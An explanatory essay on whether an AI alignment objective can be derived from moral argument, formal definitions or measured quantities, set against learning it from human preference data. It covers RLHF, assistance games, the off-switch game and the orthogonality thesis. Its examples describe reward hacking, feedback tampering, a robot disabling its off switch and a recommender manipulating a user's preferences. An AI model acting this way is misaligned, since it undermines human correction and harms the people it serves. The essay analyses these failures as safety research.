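# Can an AI alignment objective be derived from first principles rather than learned from human preference data?

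## What an alignment objective is and what deriving one would mean

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. Part of that work is deciding what a system should aim at and expressing that aim as an *objective*, a function that gives higher scores to better outcomes or actions. Developers of current language models get much of their objective by fitting a function to *preference data*, which are recorded human choices, ratings or corrections. There is also a smaller body of research on whether an objective could instead come from moral argument, from a mathematical definition that refers to people, or from a physical or statistical quantity that anyone could measure.

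### Agents, rewards and proxies

A household robot that clears the table after dinner is an *agent*, a system that receives observations (camera images, the pressure on its gripper) and responds with actions. Its *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, such as plus one for every cup that reaches the sink and minus five for every cup that breaks. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error until the total reward is high. A *utility function* scores whole states of the world, so it ranks every way the kitchen could end up. The robot's *world model* is its internal description of what exists and how the robot's actions change the world, for instance that cups are solid and fall when the gripper opens.

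Reward and utility diverge when a robot's sensors don't capture the relevant state of the world. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its reward has to be a function of its sensors, and it is not clear how to write a suitable one. Suppose the designer penalises every cup the camera can see on the table. The score improves equally whether the robot carries the cups to the sink or throws a cloth over them. A utility function over states of the kitchen would distinguish these outcomes, but only if the world model contains cups that continue to exist under cloths and the designer can define a cup in that model's terms.

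The count of visible cups is a *proxy*, an objective that the system optimises instead of the one its designers care about. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) mentions a real case from the racing game CoastRunners, where an agent that maximised its score circled indefinitely and never finished the race.

### Learning an objective from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-written reward with human judgements. A contractor watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked which was better. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to score clips in a way that predicted the contractor's choices, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to raise the predicted score. The agent's new behaviour supplied more clips to compare, and the process repeated. About an hour of human time was enough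 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to a general-purpose language model. A team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, which OpenAI used to train a reward model. OpenAI then tuned the language model to score well on the reward model.

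The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two behaviours, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the sum, over all pairs, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice.

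Suppose the kitchen robot has two ways of clearing up. In A it carries the cups one at a time, and in B all at once in a wobbling stack. A hundred people compare video clips of the two, and 73 prefer A. The best-fitting gap between the scores is then the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. Scores of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B fit, since $e^{1.5}/(e^{1.5} + e^{0.5}) \approx 4.48/(4.48 + 1.65) \approx 0.73$. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 fit equally well, because the formula depends only on the difference.

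That gap records how lopsided the choices were. It measures how much better A is only if people choose more consistently when more is at stake. The gap would also be 1 if 73 people in a hundred preferred the blue cups to the left of the red ones, even though that choice hardly matters. The formula also doesn't separate error from honest disagreement, and at least one of them is common in practice, since the contractors who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

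The final step trains the policy $\pi$ to earn a high score without drifting too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $y$ is a behaviour, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is a proxy trained on a limited sample of behaviour, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will exploit its errors. Lambert derives the exact solution in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book on the method. The solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each behaviour by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales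 the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the robot initially stacks the cups 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of careful carrying rise from 0.25 to $0.25 \times e^{1}$, or 0.68, so the robot carries carefully about 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it does so 65% of the time. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods for language models, used $\beta = 0.05$ in most of its reinforcement learning runs. At that setting, the odds of careful carrying become more than a hundred million to one. Real reward models have their own scales and real training stops short of the exact solution, so this figure does not predict how a real system would behave. In general, though, a weak penalty turns a 73-to-27 split among raters into nearly uniform behaviour.

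Newer methods change these steps. Direct preference optimisation (2023) uses the exact solution to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but Lambert stresses that a reward function is still implicit in the result. Many preference datasets now come from a strong model that rates other models' outputs, so human judgement often influences the data indirectly.

### Three meanings of "derived from first principles"

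In its most ambitious sense, deriving an alignment objective means deducing its *content* from moral argument. The result is a statement of what to pursue or avoid, such as a rule against destroying people's belongings without their consent. Gabriel describes a Kantian version, in which the only admissible principles for AI are those that people could rationally will as universal law. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes a version that rests on moral realism, the view that moral truths hold independently of human nature, so that a machine could discover them. If the deduction succeeds, its conclusion binds a household robot even if the household dislikes that conclusion.

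A *formal pointer* is a mathematical definition that picks out human values by referring to people in the world, without stating what those values are, much as "the oldest person alive in 2050" picks out somebody we can't yet name. The robot's objective might be whatever this household would endorse if its members knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error, with each of those terms defined mathematically. Gabriel discusses an informal relative, alignment with "informed preferences", and sees two difficulties. Somebody must choose the corrective filter that turns observed wishes into informed ones, so the approach is no longer strictly empirical. And a person with full information and flawless reasoning may still want to hurt someone. Under a formal pointer, human values still determine what the robot should do. Only the definition comes from first principles, and its designers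 can write it before asking anyone what they value.

A *measured objective* does not depend on what particular people want. The designer picks a physical or statistical quantity, and the machine computes it. For the robot, this could be the range of things the residents are able to do next. A robot that blocked the kitchen doorway would then score badly whether or not anyone wanted to leave. One such quantity is empowerment, which measures in bits how much a person's actions can influence later states of the world. It can be computed without surveying anyone, but someone still has to choose it as the objective.

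Designers can also combine these projects. A moral argument that freedom matters could justify measuring people's options, and a formal pointer needs some argument for pointing at considered wishes rather than actual ones.

### The is-ought gap

The need to justify that choice is an old problem. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden reads him as holding that nobody can deduce a conclusion containing moral words from premises that contain none. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap.

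Preference data fall on the "is" side of the is-ought gap. The 73 votes for careful carrying, for example, are a fact about the voters. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, notes that a person who picks one output over another may be acting on a deep ethical commitment, a whim, a wish to conform, a misunderstanding or a plan to influence the system, and that the recorded choice is the same in every case. Collecting more records of the same kind does not remove this ambiguity.

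An extra premise can link a description of what people value to a conclusion about what machines ought to do. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considers the premise "machines ought to have our values". It objects that people's behaviour includes a small but significant amount of cheating, which would do harm if machines imitated it. One could narrow the premise to the values people are proud of, but then someone has to say which behaviour counts as a lapse. Such a premise is a *normative assumption*, a claim about what counts as good or as a mistake that observation alone cannot supply. Ordinary engineering decisions also involve normative assumptions. OpenAI's team put helpfulness to the user first during training, then asked its contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, and neither priority came from comparison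 data.

Some learning methods assume that a person has a utility function and use their behaviour to estimate it. Spizzirri replies that this only moves the gap, since the assumption is itself "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". That seems only partly right, because treating people as if they had utility functions may be just a rough approximation, of the kind economists often make. The normative step is the further instruction to maximise the estimated function.

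Deriving the objective still requires a normative assumption, though in a different place. The number of bits of influence a resident has over the kitchen is a fact, but it doesn't follow that more influence is better. What the household would want after ideal reflection is also a fact, and it doesn't follow that the household should get it. A moral deduction starts from an "ought", so it doesn't have to move from facts to values, but its conclusion is only as sound as its premises. Kantians and realists think reason can establish those premises, while others disagree.

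This makes it hard to call an objective "correct". A reward model can be tested by holding back some of the human comparisons and checking how often it predicts them. A derived objective can fail logically, by contradicting itself or by not following from its axioms. If it passes, a critic who still thinks it wrong will usually describe an outcome that it scores highly and that people would hate. This is a natural criticism, but it uses human reactions as evidence about the objective, which the derivation was meant to avoid. A moral realist can reject this test on the grounds that people may be mistaken about morality, but then needs another way to tell a good derivation from a bad one.

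### Senses of "alignment", and the step from objective to system

Researchers also disagree about what an AI system should align with. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found that definitions of value alignment varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that human values are too contested and changeable to define a unique target, partly because AI systems may alter them.

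Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals that people call "alignment". Task reliability concerns whether a system does what its users or developers want. Social judiciousness concerns whether deployed systems create or worsen harmful trends in society, and takeover avoidance concerns what a very capable future system would optimise for. These ideals can conflict. Making a language model fabricate less reduces misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which worries people who fear a competent system with the wrong aims. Derived objectives fit best with takeover avoidance, because that ideal is explicitly about what a powerful system optimises for. A derivation might do little to make a system reliable at everyday tasks, such as putting cups away.

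Even a perfect objective would not guarantee a well-behaved robot. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes *outer alignment*, the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers intend, from *inner alignment*, the problem of making the trained system pursue that objective rather than a different one it may have picked up in training. Suppose the robot was trained in homes where everything on the table after dinner was dirty. It may have acquired the aim of emptying tables, and in a new home it will efficiently clear away a half-finished jigsaw. Großmann calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from misspecification, where the objective itself is wrong. Goal misgeneralisation is as much a risk for an objective proved from axioms as for one fitted to ratings. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adds that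 a capable agent with a correct objective may still behave badly while pursuing it, for example by tampering with the channel through which it receives feedback.

Whether an objective can be derived is mainly a question about specifying one. Instilling it in an AI system is an engineering problem, though the two are not fully separate. Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits moral theories that do the same, such as utilitarianism. Rights are harder to fit in, because a right is supposed to hold however large the gain from violating it. Even if someone correctly deduced that the objective should consist of rights, current training methods might not be able to instil it reliably.

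## The view that a correct objective is whatever people would want

A critic who tests a derived objective against human reactions may be using the only test available. People object to an objective because of something they care about. Appealing to a higher standard doesn't avoid this, because someone has to care about that standard to adopt it. What people care about depends on how humans happened to evolve and how particular people grew up, so nobody can deduce it in advance. If this is right, "correct" can only mean "what people would want", and developers have to study people to find that out.

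Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, defends a strong version of this view in *Value is Fragile*. He accepts that human morals can improve, but argues that any criterion of improvement "would be physically represented in our brains, and our brains alone". This argument isn't conclusive, because brains also hold everything people know about prime numbers, yet a number doesn't stop being prime when people change their minds. A moral realist can say the same of moral truths. A weaker version of the view avoids this objection. Even if moral truths exist, human judgements may be developers' only evidence of them, in which case a machine still has to learn those judgements.

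### Complexity of value

Yudkowsky claims in *Complexity of value* that an AI's utility function would have to contain a large amount of data for the AI to do the right things without observing humans again once it is finished. That amount is measured by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Another entry with the same title supports the claim with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, just distribution, freedom, and adventure and novelty. A long list doesn't prove that values are complex, since a hedonist would say that people want the other things on it for the sake of pleasure.

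Yudkowsky challenges such reductions with thought experiments that remove one component of human values at a time. Without boredom, a mind with otherwise human values would replay a single optimised experience forever. If its feelings didn't have to be about something real, the mind would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone.

Suppose, for example, that a household robot plans 100 evenings from ten activities. The favourite gives 10 units of enjoyment the first time and each of the others gives 9, but the $k$th repetition of any activity gives only $1/k$ of its original amount. If the robot's objective omits this decline, it schedules the favourite every night and predicts a total of 1,000. The household actually gets $10 \times (1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/100)$, or about 52. Rotating through all ten activities would have given about 267, but the robot rejects that plan because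 it predicts a total of only 910.

The household loses four-fifths of the value here, not all of it. How much value is lost when a component is omitted depends on how the components combine. If they add up, losing one removes only its share, but if they multiply, setting one to zero makes the total zero. Yudkowsky's claim that the future becomes worthless needs something close to multiplication for at least some components. He says there is more than one component whose omission alone would be fatal, but he doesn't say this of every component.

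Yudkowsky argues that the usefulness of exploring wouldn't make every intelligent agent value novelty. Exploring is useful only until the agent has found the best option, after which most possible optimisers would repeat it. The household robot would try each activity and then settle on the favourite. Adding a bonus for novelty would be hard, because the bonus would need a definition of which differences matter to people. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* points out that a video game level doesn't become new when its pixels change colour slightly, while nobody minds that the laws of physics are the same every day.

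This counts heavily against short derived objectives. A formula for how many options a person has, for instance, is a short program. If human values need a long one, the formula must conflict with them on some outcomes, and a powerful optimiser may well steer towards those outcomes. There is also a formal lower bound on how many bits a safe objective needs. But the argument has less force against a short objective that only limits what a robot may do, such as a rule to keep doorways clear. It also applies only to a machine that stops observing humans. An instruction like "Do what this household wants" can be short because the machine can get the missing information from the household.

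### Assistance games

One way to get those data is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that behaviour is roughly optimal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using it for alignment. A robot that copies the reward function of someone making coffee will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. Watching someone act efficiently is also often a poor way to learn, since a person who makes a cup quickly never shows the robot where the spare beans are.

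Their alternative, now usually called an *assistance game*, has two players who share a reward. The person knows a parameter $\theta$ that describes what they want. The robot has only a probability distribution over $\theta$, which it updates as it watches the person act. The best pair of policies maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

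In the paper's example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.49$, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each gives the higher combined total whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

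Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues conclude that it is best "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all". This is a slight overstatement, because the designers do give the machine a fixed purpose, which is to maximise the person's reward. They choose that purpose without preference data, and the machine learns only what the reward is.

### Why an uncertain machine defers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this setup to analyse when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose a household robot is considering throwing away a pile of papers. It assigns a 60% probability to the papers being rubbish, in which case throwing them away is worth 10, and a 40% probability to their being important, in which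 case throwing them away is worth −10. The person knows which is true.

| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (60%) | Papers are important (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out now | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the person will block the action exactly when it is harmful. If $U$ is the value of the action, the general formula for this advantage with a rational person is

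$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\}$$

which here is the smaller of 6 and 4. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. A robot that is already certain gains nothing by waiting.

But people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth $6 - 10\varepsilon$, so the robot should defer only if $\varepsilon$ is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the papers are rubbish, the threshold falls to 5%. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot defers only while the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. That is sensible, but the same reasoning makes a machine defer less as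 it becomes more confident relative to the people around it.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, since it then couldn't choose useful actions. The model also assumes the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide.

A robot can also become uncorrectable by misreading people. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) studied a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Shape A needs the next block on the side. Shape B needs blocks on the side and on top, in either order. A robot that assumes the person is acting as if alone expects a side move every time under A and half the time under B. If it initially gives A probability $b$, a side move raises this to $2b/(1+b)$. Starting from 0.3,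 the probability rises only to 0.46, so B still seems more likely and the robot completes it by putting its own block on top. A person who wanted A has no move that prevents this. The robot can avoid the mistake by treating the person's move as deliberate teaching. Someone who wanted B would then have made the unambiguous top move, so a side move must mean A.

Assistance games were long confined to toy problems, but Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Human players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Its reward depended on the house rather than the player's approval, which removed the incentive to deceive raters. Training it required a collection of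 blueprints and a model of how players behave. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose using written task descriptions, with a second model as judge. It is less clear what could serve as a blueprint for what a person wants from life.

### Preferences that change under the machine's influence

The original assistance game holds the person's preferences, $\theta$, fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets them vary from round to round. Its algorithms approach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies if the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. The guarantee fails if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. In one game with ten possible preferences and nine signals, the adversary can limit the players to an average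 reward of 0.5, while a fixed code chosen in hindsight would have earned at least 0.9. This is a worst case, since real people don't change their preferences to make an assistant fail.

More worryingly, the machine might change people to score well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once the system has converted him, he rates seeing more of them at +100 each time. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him in any interaction longer than two steps. Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents that, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. Asking Bob how he wants to be influenced doesn't help either, because the original Bob never wants to see such material,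 even if he would later come to like it, while the converted Bob always wants to see it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They also noticed that the numbers in the conspiracy theory example can describe welcome influence, such as piano lessons that a child hates at first. In that case, many people would side with the later self. So the mathematics of changing preferences doesn't determine which self to serve without an added normative assumption.

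Recent experiments suggest that talking to an AI can change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to an AI daily. Their preferences about whom to confide in shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. In separate experiments, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had asked for a human. Some of this may be ordinary learning, if people found the AI better than they expected. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 US adults worked through decisions, and those who talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gave more priority to personal concerns than a control group did, but the shift had receded by the next task.

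Defenders of preference learning can point to evidence of stability. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of participants agreed that a statement they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their views in 2025, although the share using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. People easily agree with their own earlier words, so this is a fairly weak test. The result is still compatible with the other studies if general views are steadier than the choices people make during a conversation, which would be a problem for developers who train on those choices.

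In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI will influence people's preferences, and they propose limits on how it does so. A system could change someone's preferences only by a bounded amount relative to a baseline, such as what would happen with minimal intervention. It shouldn't increase the person's factual errors or set their short-term wants against their deeper values, and the person should endorse the result in hindsight. When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should preserve their options, which introduces empowerment, a measured objective. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these limits are normative choices, and that a no-intervention baseline works badly for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction.

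Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose preferences change, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of which self's preferences should count, and machines might learn to do the same. A derived objective, such as maximising people's options, wouldn't avoid the problem, because a machine pursuing it would still change what people want.

### Disagreement and mistakes

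An assistance game with one person also leaves open whose preferences count. Suppose three residents rank dinner options. Ana prefers pasta to curry to soup, Ben prefers curry to soup to pasta, and Cleo prefers soup to pasta to curry. Majorities prefer pasta to curry, curry to soup, and soup to pasta, so majority voting picks no winner. Kanwal and Tran cite formal work that found no single objective can satisfy every user when their aims conflict. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) combines this problem with the previous one by modelling populations whose members differ and whose norms drift.

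The best reply from defenders of this view is that conflict between preferences isn't evidence of a standard outside them. Societies already handle disagreement through voting, bargaining and rights, and people have preferences about those procedures too. This seems right but incomplete, because people also disagree about procedures, and an AI developer has to pick one before the system can learn anything from the votes.

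Preferences can also be mistaken. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. This error is systematic, so a learning system can't treat it as random noise around a stable preference, and there is a proof that behaviour alone doesn't determine which choices are errors. Defenders can reply that a person's own goals, rather than an outside standard, determine what counts as a mistake. Someone who wants to recover and takes a useless drug has failed to get what they want. Kanwal and Tran report that correcting students' false beliefs about learning changed their educational preferences.

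That reply replaces what people want with what they would want if they were better informed, which is a step towards idealised preferences. It also doesn't cover someone who understands the odds perfectly, gambles away their savings and endorses the choice afterwards. A defender of the view has to either count that person's preference or explain what makes it mistaken.

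## The view that reason or moral fact can supply the objective

A moral realist can say that the gambler who understands the odds and endorses the loss still has a reason to keep the savings, whether or not they care about doing so. If such reasons exist and careful thinking can find them, designers could build an objective on them without asking anyone what they prefer.

### The case that reasoning can find values

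In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and Parfit writes that "this indifference is a bare fact." Parfit argues that the preference is irrational. If he is right, a preference can be mistaken even when it conflicts with nothing else the person wants. A realist can then ask why it is any more rational to ignore a pain because it is someone else's.

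Kantians start from what it takes to be an agent. In Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a man considers borrowing money on a promise he knows he won't keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so he can't consistently want his rule to be universal while he relies on it. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth tried to derive rights from agency. He argues that every agent must claim a right to freedom and some well-being, because acting for any purpose requires them. An agent's only ground for this claim is that it is an agent, so to be consistent, it must grant the same right to every other agent. This would forbid a machine to take away people's freedom.

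The step from needing something to having a right to it is weak. A machine can believe that it needs electricity, and resist losing it, without believing that anyone who unplugs it does wrong. To be consistent, it then has to accept only that people need their freedom and will resist losing it. A 2015 article on Oxford University Press's blog adds that a Kantian convergence would cover only rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A machine could be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without having any of these.

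A more modest claim, which needs neither moral facts nor rights, is that rational agents with different goals may still do best by cooperating. Suppose two machines deal with each other every day. Each earns 3 a day if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a machine that exploits a cooperative partner earns 5 and leaves the partner with 0. Each cooperates until the other exploits it, and then never again. If a machine values tomorrow's earnings at a fraction $\delta$ of today's, steady cooperation is worth $3/(1-\delta)$ and exploiting the partner is worth $5+\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good whenever $\delta \geq 1/2$, whatever the machines want to do with their earnings.

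But this depends on what each side loses when the partnership ends. A machine that can earn 4 a day alone has no reason to accept 3 a day from a partnership, however patient it is. A machine much more capable than people might be in that position, so this reasoning would protect people least against the machines they have most reason to fear. *Against Coercion* considers whether an AI might adopt evolved human moral values as part of its own worldview. But those values evolved among creatures of roughly equal strength, so a much more capable machine might have no reason to adopt them.

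If there are moral facts, Spizzirri points out, alignment becomes a problem of estimating them. But realist theories disagree radically about what the facts are, and it is unclear how anyone would check that an estimate reflected the facts rather than the biases of the people it came from. Constructivists, who think values are the product of a rational procedure, could encode the procedure instead. Spizzirri considers this the stronger proposal because it at least comes with a method.

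Many philosophers reason about morality by adjusting particular judgements, general principles and background theories to one another, rather than by deducing conclusions from a single rule. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes this method, following John Rawls. On this account, people's preferences are evidence but not the final standard. Parfit's example also depends on a fact about people. It persuades because most who hear it find the man's preference absurd. A machine that did ethics by this method would start from human judgements, though it might end up overruling many of them.

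### Yudkowsky's early belief

*Against Coercion* describes what would follow if moral realism were true and an AI were a genuine moral agent. The AI would voluntarily adopt the objective values, whatever its designers wanted, and would disagree with people only where their list of values was wrong. One likely disagreement is over the status of the AI itself.

Yudkowsky once believed something similar about superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls thinking that his own ethics plainly depended on his intelligence, and that nobody could explain a cooperation problem like the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. He concluded that a superintelligence would have to be supremely moral.

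*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs an argument for building a superintelligence that Yudkowsky held by 1997. If life has no meaning, all outcomes have equal utility, so that possibility makes no difference to any decision. If life does have a meaning, humans have failed to find it, but a superintelligence could. On this argument, anyone who warned that the machine would wipe out humanity had to be claiming either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right. The argument omits the possibility that a machine could work out what is right and do something else. Yudkowsky later traced this gap to an assumption he hadn't noticed, that any mind which derived a "should" would be bound by it.

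He dropped the belief in the early 2000s. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he credits the change to a science fiction story he was writing about a physical effect that forces a chosen outcome to happen. The effect had no mind, yet it narrowed the future to a few outcomes, as natural selection and human planning do. He came to think of intelligence as a way to steer the future, using a model to predict the outcomes of actions and a utility function to rank them. The same intelligence with a different utility function would steer toward different outcomes. He concluded that his earlier design would have turned everything in reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

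He gave a shorter version in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). For any mind that is appalled at the idea of filling the universe with paperclips, one can find where that preference entered the system and describe a slightly different mind with the preference reversed. Starting with no values doesn't help because, as Yudkowsky argues in *Could Anything Be Right?*, thinking about morality means running some particular computation, and an empty mind has no way to choose one or interpret its output.

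These arguments establish that a brilliant mind with terrible goals is possible, but they give little evidence of how often one would arise. Roko, a commenter on the 2008 post, objected that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become optimisers of a fixed utility function.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made the claim about possible minds precise in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*, because it treats intelligence and goals as independent axes on a graph. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may be unable to hold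 a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

On this definition Parfit's man is not a counterexample, since he could be irrational about Tuesdays and still plan the rest of his life brilliantly. Bostrom argues similarly that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. It might also have other desires strong enough to override the moral motive. The thesis denies that high intelligence guarantees good goals, but it doesn't refute moral realism, and Bostrom doesn't present it as a refutation.

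To restore the guarantee, a realist needs a link between moral belief and motivation. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines an argument from Olle Häggström that supplies one. If there are knowable moral truths, a superintelligence would know them. If *moral internalism* is also true, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it, so a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

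Each premise has respectable support. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

Dung replies that even strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a superintelligence wrote excellent ethics papers, stated that killing is wrong, and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting". Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgement motivates only those who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

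A problem with this reply is that it implies a machine could be superintelligent and still be unable to make a sincere moral judgement. *the domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. This objection is correct if being intelligent includes grasping moral truths. Bostrom's definition of intelligence excludes this, which protects his thesis but makes it less informative about real machines. A machine that learned to reason well about everything else might also learn to reason well about its goals.

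Dung reports a more empirical case from Peter Railton, who suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethically relevant features may develop together. Railton's evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, a highly intelligent system would tend to be moral by default, though not necessarily. Dung replies that a system can understand morality without being motivated by it. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would predict that changing this goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would have no motivation to change it, however well it understood ethics.

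Dung also offers evidence from reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, including a poor proxy like the score in CoastRunners. This makes orthogonality plausible for current methods, but Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce abilities as broad as a superintelligence's. The evidence is also limited because a trained system can learn aims that differ from its reward function. Still, anyone who would rely on intelligence to produce morality has the burden of proof, because a mistake could be fatal and nobody has shown that the two go together in machines.

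### Bostrom's moral-rightness proposal

If a machine can understand what is right without doing it, designers could try to make doing what is right its goal. Bostrom (2006) suggested in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* that a superintelligence could surpass humans at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he considers giving a machine the goal of doing what is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is.

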